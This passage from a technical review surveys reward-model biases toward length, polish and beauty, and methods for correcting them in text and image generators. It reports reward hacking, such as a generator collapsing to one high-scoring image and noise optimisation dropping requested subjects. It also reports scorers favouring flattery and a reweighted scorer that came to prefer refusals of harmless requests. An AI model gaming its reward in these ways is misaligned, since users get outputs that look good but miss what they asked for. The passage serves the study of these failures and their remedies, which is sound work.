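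The team added this score to each of the original rewards and repeated the training. GPT-4o then rated the results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce an image of mooncakes. Consistency measures how well the image fits the prompt.

| Janus-Pro version and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
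|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and artefact penalty | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| HPS, object detector and artefact penalty | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and artefact penalty | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
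| HPS and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, object detector and artefact penalty | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

("Untrained" here means before training on any of these rewards.)

The penalty mainly improved realism, and it made images somewhat less attractive. It had little effect on consistency with the prompt, which is unsurprising because its scorer detects malformed limbs, not missing objects such as the mooncakes. For the larger model, training on HPS with the penalty still produced images that matched the prompt slightly less well than those made without training, whereas adding the object detector clearly raised consistency.

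Training on a preference for beauty doesn't always make images less correct. Training on HPS alone raised the smaller model's consistency from 0.242 to 0.296, even though the object detector's score fell during training. For the larger model, however, it lowered both consistency and realism and raised only aesthetics.

The difference may arise because the smaller model started with many poor images. Making these clearer could improve both their looks and their match to the prompt, while a better generator would have fewer such easy gains. This is a guess, and the comparison covers only two sizes of one model. On another benchmark, LMM4LMM, HPS training hardly changed how well the smaller model's images matched their prompts (0.506 before and 0.507 after).

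### Following the gradient of an image score

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which requires only each image's score. Developers can also train an image generator more directly, because image scorers are neural networks that take in pixels. They can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, then use that gradient to adjust the generator's weights. Text consists of separate tokens, which don't allow such small continuous changes.

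*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) calls its version of this method DRaFT. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise over many steps, 50 in the paper's experiments. DRaFT can send the gradient back through all of them, but sending it through only the last step worked better because gradients through the full chain tended to explode. DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did.

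The images improved at first, but with further training the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring image each time. The formula for the optimum predicts this if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting point, because as β approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring output. Randomly switching off as much as 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training didn't prevent the collapse.

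The style of the images depended on the scorer. Training with HPSv2 made them more colourful and less photorealistic. A generator trained with it on 45 prompts, each naming an animal, also applied that style to other subjects.

Clark and colleagues then trained a generator on hundreds of thousands of prompts, using a combination of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor as the reward. Its images became more detailed and stylised, and some matched their prompts better. For "a raccoon washing dishes", the original generator's images matched the prompt less than half the time, while the trained generator's almost always did. But the trained generator sometimes added detail when the prompt specified a simple style. Similarly, the aesthetically tuned generators in Guo and colleagues' tests did not follow requests for unattractive images.

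### How far to let the generator move

Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, used this kind of gradient training with a KL penalty for moving away from the original generator. Their generator was a consistency model, which makes an image in a few steps (eight in this case), and they tried several penalty strengths.

With a strong penalty, people preferred the images about as often as the scorer predicted. As the team weakened the penalty, both the actual and predicted preference rates rose, but the predicted rate rose faster. The actual rate peaked at a β of 0.0001 and then fell as the penalty weakened further, while the predicted rate kept rising.

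This β can't be compared directly with the 0.1 in the worked example, because its effect depends on its size relative to typical differences in score. HPSv2 gave the untrained generator's images an average of 0.261, so a lead of 0.2 would be very large on that scale. The team also summed the KL penalty over the generation steps.

The table compares the generator before training with two versions trained on HPSv2, using measures that played no part in the training.

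| Version | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | BLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.005 | 0.254 | 0.456 | 0.023 |
| HPSv2, no penalty | 6.538 | 0.247 | 0.463 | 0.298 |
| HPSv2, KL penalty | 6.394 | 0.263 | 0.479 | 0.651 |

Without a penalty, the images gained most in aesthetics, but their CLIP score for matching the prompt fell slightly below its starting level. Their BLIP score rose a little, so the evidence that they became less faithful is weak. With the penalty, aesthetics improved less, but all four measures improved and the images matched their prompts better than before training. This suggests that the trade-off appears mainly when training goes too far.

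Besides using a KL penalty, developers can limit the change by scaling it down after training. Clark and colleagues could do this because they stored DRaFT's changes as a separate set of weights. When they trained on HPSv2 and checked the results with PickScore, scaling down the changes worked better than a KL penalty or stopping early. It also needs only one training run, while each strength of KL penalty needs its own.

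### More words or different pixels

The same formula applies to text and images, but their generators can respond to it differently. A language model can keep everything in an answer and add more, up to the length limit. An image generator usually has a fixed number of pixels, so it can raise the score only by changing those pixels. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, training on HPS produced stronger colours and busier backgrounds, and training on the object detector produced simpler compositions.

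A generator can add text without removing a correct statement, although the addition creates more chances for error. In an image, a new background has to replace part of the old one, and a change in composition can move an object out of its requested place. Colour changes are less of a problem, because a saturated picture can still show a handbag to the left of a toaster, as requested.

Growth in text length is also easier to notice than growth in image polish, which no single number measures. Researchers mostly rely on other scorers to detect it, and these may share the bias. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, a researcher watching only the aesthetic predictor would have thought training was going well, while the object detector's score was falling.

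## Changing the preference data

Reward models learn their preference for polish from labelled pairs, so developers can try to remove it by changing the pairs. They can check and relabel existing pairs, add new ones made for the purpose, or give some existing pairs more weight. Researchers have tried all three on text, but only versions of the first two on images.

### Checking labels at scale

For the Skywork-Reward-V2 scorers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. The first stage covered about a million pairs, in eight rounds that each worked roughly as follows:

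1. A language model wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain.
2. People labelled some of the pairs using these notes and outside tools. They had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code.
3. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the pairs labelled by people.
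4. For each test pair, they retrieved similar pairs that nobody had checked yet. They took eight if the reward model had chosen wrongly, four if it had given the right answer a 60% chance, and one if it had given it a 90% chance.
5. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

In the second stage, the best reward model so far checked the millions of remaining pairs. A pair stayed if its existing label matched the model's choice, and language models judged the others. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided another check.

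The human work seems to have mattered most. In a test on one round, labelling by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. People who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it from 71.0 to 71.4, but scores in that test differed by up to 0.6 points between subsets of the data. People who also had the notes raised it to 72.1, and those with both notes and tools raised it to 74.2. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to an early version didn't improve on the starting model, which fits the theory that more pairs from the same source repeat the same misleading cues.

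This procedure does not target length or formatting. The second stage could preserve a bias, because a reward model that favours long answers will agree with a label that wrongly favours a long answer. The results on RM-Bench are still very good. The table compares two scorers built on Llama 3.1 8B. The first comes from *Patterning in Practice*, which used an older Skywork dataset.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
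|---|---|---|---|
| About 75,000 older Skywork pairs | 86.2 | 71.5 | 46.6 |
| 26 million curated pairs | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

Accuracy rose by more than 23 points in the Normal group, where the styles match, so the second scorer is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That alone would make it less dependent on style. The second scorer also had different training settings and more data as well as better data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking labels. Even after curation, the scorer still gives lower scores to correct maths solutions when they are padded.

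### What an agreement filter removes from image data

HPSv3 is the closest image counterpart, but Ma and colleagues assessed the quality of its data by whether annotators agreed, whereas Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people verify what could be verified. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and trained only on pairs with a confidence of at least 95%.

The raters worked quickly, averaging 9.6 and 5.7 seconds per pair in the two examples that Ma and colleagues publish. Their guidelines mentioned detail, artistry and aesthetics, and included the instruction "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Raters who follow this advice will sometimes agree on the prettier image even though it fits the prompt less well.

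Ma and colleagues present high agreement among raters as a sign of reliable data. Agreement averaged 76.5% in their dataset and 59.9% in its predecessor, HPDv2. But Wu and colleagues, who built HPDv2, found that raters agree more when the two images come from generators of very different quality. The newer dataset adds good photographs and images from recent generators to the output of very old ones, so part of the increase may come from easier comparisons. In easy comparisons, one image usually wins on both looks and faithfulness, so a scorer can't learn from them which quality matters more.

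Filtering for agreement makes this worse because it removes pairs that people disagree on. Suppose nine people judge each pair, and a pair is kept only if at least eight agree. If each person has a 95% chance of choosing the same image, the pair is kept 93% of the time. If 60% of people go by the request and 40% by their own taste, it is kept about 7% of the time. If these divided pairs made up 10% of the data before filtering and the rest were of the first kind, they would make up less than 1% afterwards.

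This supports Guo and colleagues' suspicion that the confidence filter caused HPSv3's trouble with requests for unattractive images, but that filter applied to only about 43% of the 1.5 million training pairs. Another 16% came from HPDv2 and passed through a filtering model, and the remaining 41% were Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney pairs that went through neither filter. The prompts may matter more than the filter, because many were captions of photographs chosen for their beauty, and few such captions would ask for blur or bad lighting.

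The team also trained the same network separately on HPDv2, ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic, but tested these versions only for agreement with human choices. Testing them on Guo and colleagues' prompts would show how much the choice of dataset matters, but isolating the filter's effect would require retraining without it.

A filter could instead keep disagreements that have an identifiable cause. If raters judged beauty and match to the prompt separately, developers could keep a pair in which everyone found one image prettier and the other more faithful. Changing the instructions to raters might also help. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* found a weaker attractiveness bias when people ranked faces by fidelity, but no one has trained a scorer to test this.

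### Adding pairs that isolate substance

When the better answer is also the longer one, the label is already right, so checking it doesn't help. Developers can instead add pairs in which only one quality changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that does this without needing a list of the biases to remove.

For each question, a language model lists the qualities that should decide which answer is better, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites a good answer to make it worse in one of these respects, or a weak answer to make it better. The original and the rewrite form a new pair in which the better answer is known.

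Such rewrites are rarely perfect, because making an answer clearer may also make it longer. To counter this, the team attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Neither answer is now any use, so their remaining differences shouldn't affect the score. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\bigr]$$

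This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction. Before training, the team discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks confidently and correctly.

With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, Crome raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley–Terry scorer from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 83.5%. Crome's advantage over RRM came mostly from safety questions, where it scored 84.1% against RRM's 73.1%. RRM did better on the hard chat questions, with 69.2% against Crome's 65.8%.

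A more relevant test is reWordBench, which changes the wording or layout of its examples without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. In a version of the experiment in which an open model wrote the new pairs, average accuracy was 60.0% for an ordinary scorer, 64.7% for RRM and 67.9% for Crome. Every version of Crome with tied pairs did better than one with only the rewritten answers, so the ties seem to contribute.

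These results are good evidence of robustness to small changes, but they don't show whether Crome prefers a short right answer to a long wrong one, because the team didn't test it on RM-Bench. The tied pairs may also fail to remove a length bias, since a network could learn to give all irrelevant answers similar scores while still favouring length among relevant ones. Ties between two correct answers to the same question would prevent this. The team tried something similar by rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one in substance while keeping its own style. This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

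### What has been tried with images

Image researchers have tried the half of this idea that isolates substance. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* pairs one image with a right and a wrong caption as prompts. It converts existing tests of visual understanding into these pairs, which is cheap because it requires no new images or human labels.

The benefit carried over to image generation. On GenEval, the resulting scorer beat the alternatives by an average of 4.0% when choosing among finished images and by 5.5% when used for training. The alternatives included HPSv3, which was trained on about six times as many preference pairs. The team also tried to protect the base model's visual skills without changing the data, by training fewer of its weights or by averaging the trained weights with the original ones, but neither method worked well.

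Caption pairs train a scorer to recognise what is in a picture, but they don't directly discourage it from rewarding beauty, because both prompts share one image. That requires pairs of images with the same content but a different finish. PickScore's loss already accepts ties, so it could be trained on such pairs, labelled as ties, without changing the loss.

Several studies have made suitable images for other purposes. Mannering and colleagues made 16,000 edited faces, each with one attribute changed, but used them only to test finished scorers. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) makes 100 altered versions of the preferred image in each pair, combining 3 to 11 changes such as noise, blur, colour shifts and warping. It compares them using reward scores, not tie labels. If the scorer penalises blur, this could reinforce the penalty, even for prompts that ask for blur. Some of the changes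 also remove part of the picture, so they don't keep the content fixed.

A milder approach is to vary the colours of the training images at random, so that a scorer can't rely on their exact values. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* changes brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% up or down, shifts the hue slightly and adds faint noise to every image. These changes are too small to hide a strong preference for vivid colour. If the winning image is 20% more saturated than the loser, even the largest opposing changes leave it about 9% more saturated (1.20 × 0.95 against 1.05). Larger changes might work better, but they could also make the label wrong. No published test seems to show whether colour variation of any size makes a scorer less biased towards beauty.

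Tie labels are harder to justify for images than for text, because most people who ask for a photograph of a dog want a clean one. It might be better to label the same clean and noisy images twice, preferring the clean one for an ordinary prompt and the noisy one for a prompt that asks for noise. A scorer that always favoured the clean image would then get one of the two comparisons wrong, so it would have to use the prompt to get both right. Guo and colleagues' test already contains the two images and both captions for each example, but nobody seems to have trained a scorer this way.

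### Giving existing pairs different weights

In *Patterning in Practice*, George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet kept their data and changed how much each pair counted. They first trained a scorer based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs. Then they made small random changes to its weights to produce many versions that all still fitted the training data fairly well.

These versions show which training pairs are responsible for the bias. If the versions that fit a particular pair best tend to do worse on the Hard group of RM-Bench, giving that pair more weight would probably make Hard accuracy worse. For pair j, the team measures this effect, which they call a susceptibility, as

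$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\bigr]$$

where φ is the loss on a benchmark group, ℓ_j is the loss on the pair and L is the average training loss. A positive value means that more weight on the pair should raise the benchmark loss.

Each pair has three such values, for Easy, Normal and Hard. The team chose a target change in the three losses, dμ = (2, −1, −2), which raises the loss on Easy and lowers it on the other two. The weight of each pair is then

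$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\chi_j^{\top}\bigl(\chi\chi^{\top}\bigr)^{-1} d\mu$$

The matrix χ contains the values for all the pairs, and the inverse corrects for the three losses tending to move together. The constant α sets the strength of the change. Without the correction, a pair with effects of 0.1, 0 and −0.2 would score 0.1 × 2 + 0 + (−0.2) × (−2) = 0.6, so its weight would rise above 1.

About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained a new scorer on the reweighted data. The table shows averages over five runs. The last row uses a finer target, with separate goals for five types of question.

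| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-part target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The scorer relied less on style, but the slight fall in Normal accuracy shows that it was no better at recognising correct answers. By contrast, the curated Skywork data raised accuracy in all three groups. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the right answer is also the more elaborate one in practice.

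The gain was also uneven across domains. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points in chat and 13.7 in maths, but by only 0.3 in code. Since the four domains count equally, chat accounts for 9 of the 14.2 points gained overall.

The team used RM-Bench both to define the weights and to measure the result, so the gain partly reflects training towards the test. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, though the team also consulted it when choosing the target. The three-part target lowered the RewardBench 2 score only slightly, which suggests that it did little general damage, while the finer target lowered the score by 4.3 points.

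### The safety side effect

The average hides a serious failure on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right answer is a full reply and the wrong one is a refusal. Easy accuracy on these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, while Hard accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. The scorer had overcorrected and now did better when the right answer was the plainer one.

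Each pair has its own weight, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 training pairs in which a full reply had been preferred to a refusal less than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had their labels swapped. The method had treated a sensible preference for helpful replies as part of the preference for length.

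Resetting these weights to 1 reduced the fall in Easy accuracy on such questions from 44.1 points to 13.3, without reducing the overall gain on Hard. With the finer target, the fall was only 1.7 points.

Length was the visible feature most closely related to the weights. When the team tried a simpler method that set weights by length alone, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. They didn't tune this version, so a gentler one might do better.

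### Using the weights on other models

Calculating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, which is a lot for a dataset of this size, but developers can reuse the resulting weights for other models. Weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2-billion version and 13.6 for the 27-billion version. Easy accuracy fell by 17.7 and 16.0 points, so the drawback transferred too. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Hard gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The weights therefore reflect properties of the data that matter across the Gemma family but much less for the Llama model.

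No published study seems to have applied this method to image scorers. It needs a benchmark that varies polish and correctness separately, as RM-Bench does. Guo and colleagues' test consists mostly of pairs in which the unattractive image is correct, so it could supply a Hard group but not the other two. Weights based on a simple measure such as colour would be easier to calculate, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* shows that a language model can rate colour across a sample of training pairs. But such weights would be the image equivalent of weighting by length alone, which worked badly for text.

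An image version could also have its own form of the safety problem. When a well-drawn hand beats one with six fingers, the winner is both more attractive and more correct, so the pair may look like evidence of a bias towards beauty. Reducing the pair's weight or swapping its label would teach the scorer to accept deformed hands.

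## Correcting the score for style

Many developers use a reward model that another group trained, so they can't change its preference data, but they can still correct its scores. Most corrections estimate how much of a score comes from a feature such as length and then subtract that amount.

### Subtracting a length penalty

In the simplest version, φ is the amount of the feature in answer y to prompt x, and α is the number of points to take off for each unit:

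$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\phi(x,y)$$

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tests a length penalty of 0.001 points per character (α = 0.001), so 1,000 extra characters lower an answer's score by one point. If two answers had equal scores before the penalty, the predicted chance that an answer 1,000 characters longer is preferred falls from 50% to 27%.

A fixed penalty assumes that every extra character adds the same amount to the score. A second method, locally weighted regression, fits a smooth curve of score against length, then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. The table shows how both methods affect the RM-Bench accuracy of two scorers.

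| Scorer and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM, regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX (7 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

A scorer that ignores style must lose the part of its Easy accuracy that came from style, so some of the drop that the paper treats as a drawback is unavoidable. With regression, GRM's three results lie within about three points of each other, which is close to what a neutral scorer would show. Regression overcorrected FsfairX, which now does much better when the right answer is the plainer one. Normal accuracy changed by less than two points in every case, so neither method made the scorers much better or worse at recognising errors.

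Regression can reduce the correlation between score and length across prompts but strengthen it among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers that training compares. *Reward Bias Substitution* applied regression to five scorers and pooled the answers to many different prompts. The average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation for the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 scorer went from +0.09 to −0.23. Regression also made the Allen Institute's scorer less accurate at choosing the best of 64 maths solutions, with accuracy falling from 71.5% to 67.9%.

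### Removing a direction from the network

Counting characters is easy, but there is no equally simple count for a hesitant tone. Fein and colleagues therefore measure the feature inside the scorer. They collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in that feature, such as a padded and a concise correct solution to the same problem. Then they average the network's final internal state h over each group and take the difference, scaled to length 1, as the feature's direction p. At scoring time they remove some or all of the state's component along that direction:

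$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

If the scorer's last step is a linear layer, r = wᵀh + b, this turns out to be another subtraction from the score:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h)$$

The factor pᵀh is how strongly the network registers the feature in this answer, and wᵀp is how many points the last layer adds per unit of the feature. Suppose the layer adds 0.5 points per unit of length. A long wrong answer scores 5.0 and measures 4 units, while a short correct one scores 4.2 and measures 1. Fully removing the length feature lowers the wrong answer's score by 2 points to 3.0 and the correct answer's by 0.5 to 3.7, so the correct answer now ranks higher.

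The same formula can correct a bias in either direction. If a scorer penalises length, wᵀp is negative, so removing the direction gives points back to long answers. Fein and colleagues found this pattern on RewardBench 2. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa scorer, but rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for the overcorrected Skywork Llama scorer. Average accuracy over the five scorers fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, which the team counts as no real loss, using a generous margin of five points.

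The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval improved for four of the five corrected scorers when they chose the best of 64 answers to chat prompts. The Allen Institute's scorer got worse, winning only 46.2% of comparisons with its uncorrected version. On maths, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The newer scorers had little to gain on maths because length hardly affected their choices among ordinary solutions of similar length.

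### Tone and flattery

Removing the hedging direction worked fairly well. Each scorer then preferred direct answers on questions where it could recognise the right answer, and preferred hedged answers on questions where it couldn't. The direction came from a single hedging sentence, but removing it also affected how the scorers treated hedges worded differently. On RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the answers that the scorers favoured only after the correction as more uncertain.

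The strength of the removal matters more for stated confidence. The table shows the correlation between the confidence label a scorer favoured and its success on the question, at different values of α.

| Scorer | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Allen Institute's Llama-3.1-8B scorer | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
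| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full removal doubled the first scorer's correlation but destroyed most of the useful signal in the other two. In those two, the direction that unduly favoured confidence also carried some information about whether the confidence was justified.

Flattery was harder still to correct. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each scorer could get right without help. When the suggestion was wrong, the scorers favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the scorers agree less with users who were right. They conclude that linear removal suits simple features such as length and hedging, but not features that the network mixes with signs of quality.

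### Fixing individual neurons

The 2026 paper that tested the length penalty proposes an alternative, CIRM, which changes individual neurons. The team used 500 examples to correlate each neuron's activity with five measurable features, such as length, bold markers and the share of the answer's words that repeat the prompt. CIRM holds the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values while the network scores an answer. Those neurons therefore have the same values for both answers in a pair and can't contribute to the difference in score.

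The correction changed very little on RM-Bench. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM and grew from 38.6 to 39.9 for FsfairX. A correction that leaves almost all of the style effect in place will naturally have few side effects, yet the paper presents the lack of a large trade-off as an advantage over length penalties. The correction changed only about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, which the team suspects limited the result.

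The effect was clearer when the team used the corrected scorers to label answers and trained language models on those labels. With GRM as the labeller, a Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, while its answers stayed about the same length. The simple length penalty raised that rate further, to 44.5%, and shortened the answers by more than a quarter, but the ordinary win rate, which doesn't discount length, fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Which correction looks better depends on how far one trusts an AI judge that may itself be biased towards long answers.

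### Choosing a correction for each dataset

*BiasReducer* edits only the weights w of the scorer's last layer. For each attribute, it finds a direction C in the internal state that varies with the attribute, then reduces the weights along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C$$

(The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) When C is scaled to length 1, this edit changes scores exactly as Fein and colleagues' removal does, with λ in place of α. The two methods differ in how they find the direction, how they set the strength and when they apply the edit.

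The team found directions by training a small network to represent attributes such as length, confidence, hedging and emoji use as separate numbers, using measured differences and deliberate rewrites. For each attribute, the team chose the edit strength that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set limit. On a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how closely they vary with the score and by how much each edit would change the score. It then applies the top few edits without using labels from that dataset.

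The table gives average accuracy over five scorers. RRM, the comparison method, needs further training on artificial pairs.

| Test | Original | RRM | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard group | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Chatbot comparisons won by the shorter answer | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench, a broader test of superficial biases | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

A simple length penalty would also help on the first two tests, so JudgeBiasBench is better evidence for choosing edits by dataset. On that benchmark, the edit that had looked best on the original data gained only 1.0 point, while choosing an edit for each dataset gained 6.0.

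Because the ranking doesn't use labels, the method may remove a justified preference for length. If the better answers in a dataset really are longer, length will vary closely with the score there too.

Training with the edited scorer limited how much answers lengthened. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original Mistral-based scorer, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated answers from the model trained with the edited scorer as slightly better (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and less flattering. For a Llama model, quality was the same with either scorer.

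### Why beauty is harder to subtract

These methods need a way to measure the unwanted feature, or at least pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. They also assume that the feature deserves no credit of its own. Length is easy to measure. It sometimes deserves credit, since some users ask for a long essay, but an explicit request for length is easy to spot in a prompt.

Beauty has no agreed unit of measurement. A developer could subtract the LAION predictor's score from HPSv3's, but the predictor's bias toward street scenes and landscapes would then affect the result. The attractiveness correction by Mannering and colleagues is the closest equivalent for images of a length penalty, and it works only because faces are a narrow enough subject for a network to predict their average attractiveness ratings.

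Removing a direction from an image scorer would create a further problem. PickScore and HPSv2 compute the score as an inner product of an image vector f(x) and a prompt vector t(c). If p were a direction for beauty, removing it from the image vector would subtract

$$\bigl(f(x)^{\top}p\bigr)\bigl(p^{\top}t(c)\bigr)$$

The second factor depends on the prompt. Suppose an image's beauty measures 0.8, and the factor is 0.5 for a prompt requesting a glamorous portrait, 0.2 for an ordinary request and −0.3 for a prompt requesting an ugly, blurred snapshot. Beauty then adds 0.40 to the first score and 0.16 to the second, and subtracts 0.24 from the third. Removing the direction sets all three contributions to zero, so the scorer loses both its general bias towards beauty and its ability to adjust for prompts that ask for beauty or ugliness. PickScore would lose a useful ability, because it usually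 chose the ugly image when the prompt asked for one.

A smaller edit would subtract only the average effect over many prompts. If the average factor is 0.2, the three contributions become 0.24, 0 and −0.40. This removes the general bias but keeps the response to requests. It still requires a direction for beauty, and people with different ideas of beauty will disagree about which pairs define it.

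### Scoring one image under two prompts

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, avoid measuring beauty altogether. Their method, SRPO, scores each image twice with the same scorer. One prompt starts with a phrase for a wanted quality, such as "Realistic photo", and the other with a phrase for an unwanted one, such as "CG Render". The reward is the difference:

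$$r_{\text{rel}}(x) = f(x)^{\top}\bigl(t_{\text{wanted}} - t_{\text{unwanted}}\bigr)$$

Anything that raises the score equally under both prompts cancels out, including general biases such as those the team reports towards reddish tones in HPSv2, purple in PickScore and overexposure in ImageReward. No one has to identify these biases first. Shen and colleagues argue that the more common remedy, adding several scorers together, only balances one bias against another. For example, CLIP's bias towards dark images can offset HPSv2.1's bias towards saturated ones.

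The team used HPSv2.1 to train FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, and had trained annotators grade images for 500 prompts. The table shows the share of images graded "excellent" and two automatic scores. DanceGRPO is an earlier reinforcement learning method for image generators. Direct-Align is the team's training procedure with the ordinary score.

| Training | Realism | Aesthetics | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
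|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.289 | 0.678 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 8.5% | 0.297 | 0.585 |
| Direct-Align | 5.9% | 8.7% | 0.294 | 0.668 |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 40.5% | 0.289 | 0.665 |

Training on the ordinary score raised that score but made images slightly less realistic. SRPO did not change the score but produced far more images that people called realistic. The comparison with Direct-Align suggests that the relative score accounts for most of the improvement.

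The result is weaker evidence about correctness. Both prompts contain the same request, so an image that leaves out a requested dog loses points under both, and much of that penalty cancels too. The GenEval score fell slightly. SRPO replaced a bias towards gloss with a bias towards realism, which the developer chose and the annotators liked.

The developer's choice of words is also limited. Words that are common in the scorer's training data, such as "painting", steer the generator well. "Cyberpunk" is rarer there, and training with it produced grid-like artefacts. For predictors that don't take a prompt, the team instead scored each image with and without a little added noise and used the difference between the two scores.

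### Keeping close to the original images

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) limits how far a developer can raise the score, without changing how the score is calculated. It deals with methods that raise an image's score by adjusting only the generator's starting noise, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did. DNO, an earlier method of this kind, keeps the new noise similar to the old. Zhai and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a completely different picture.

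MIRA instead penalises change in the distribution of images. If z₀ is the original noise, z the adjusted noise and c the prompt, it minimises

$$-r(x,c) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x \mid z,c)\,\|\,p(x \mid z_0,c)\bigr)$$

This is the KL penalty from training, applied while making a single image. Nobody can calculate the divergence exactly for images, so the team approximates it from the generator's denoising steps. The estimate was sometimes slightly negative, which a true KL divergence never is, so a separate measure of drift was a useful check. On that measure, images made with MIRA differed from the generator's ordinary output by 0.063, compared with 0.281 for DNO.

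When DNO raised the LAION aesthetic score on a prompt for a fly, it made an attractive picture with no fly in it. When the reward was darkness, it made almost black images and left out the white cat that the prompt asked for. MIRA kept the subjects but got lower scores. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to those from DNO 80.3% of the time when both methods optimised the aesthetic score with Stable Diffusion 1.5. With a newer generator and HPSv2 as the reward, the figure was only 55.8%. This could mean that HPSv2, which uses the prompt when scoring an image, is harder to exploit, or that the newer generator drifts less.

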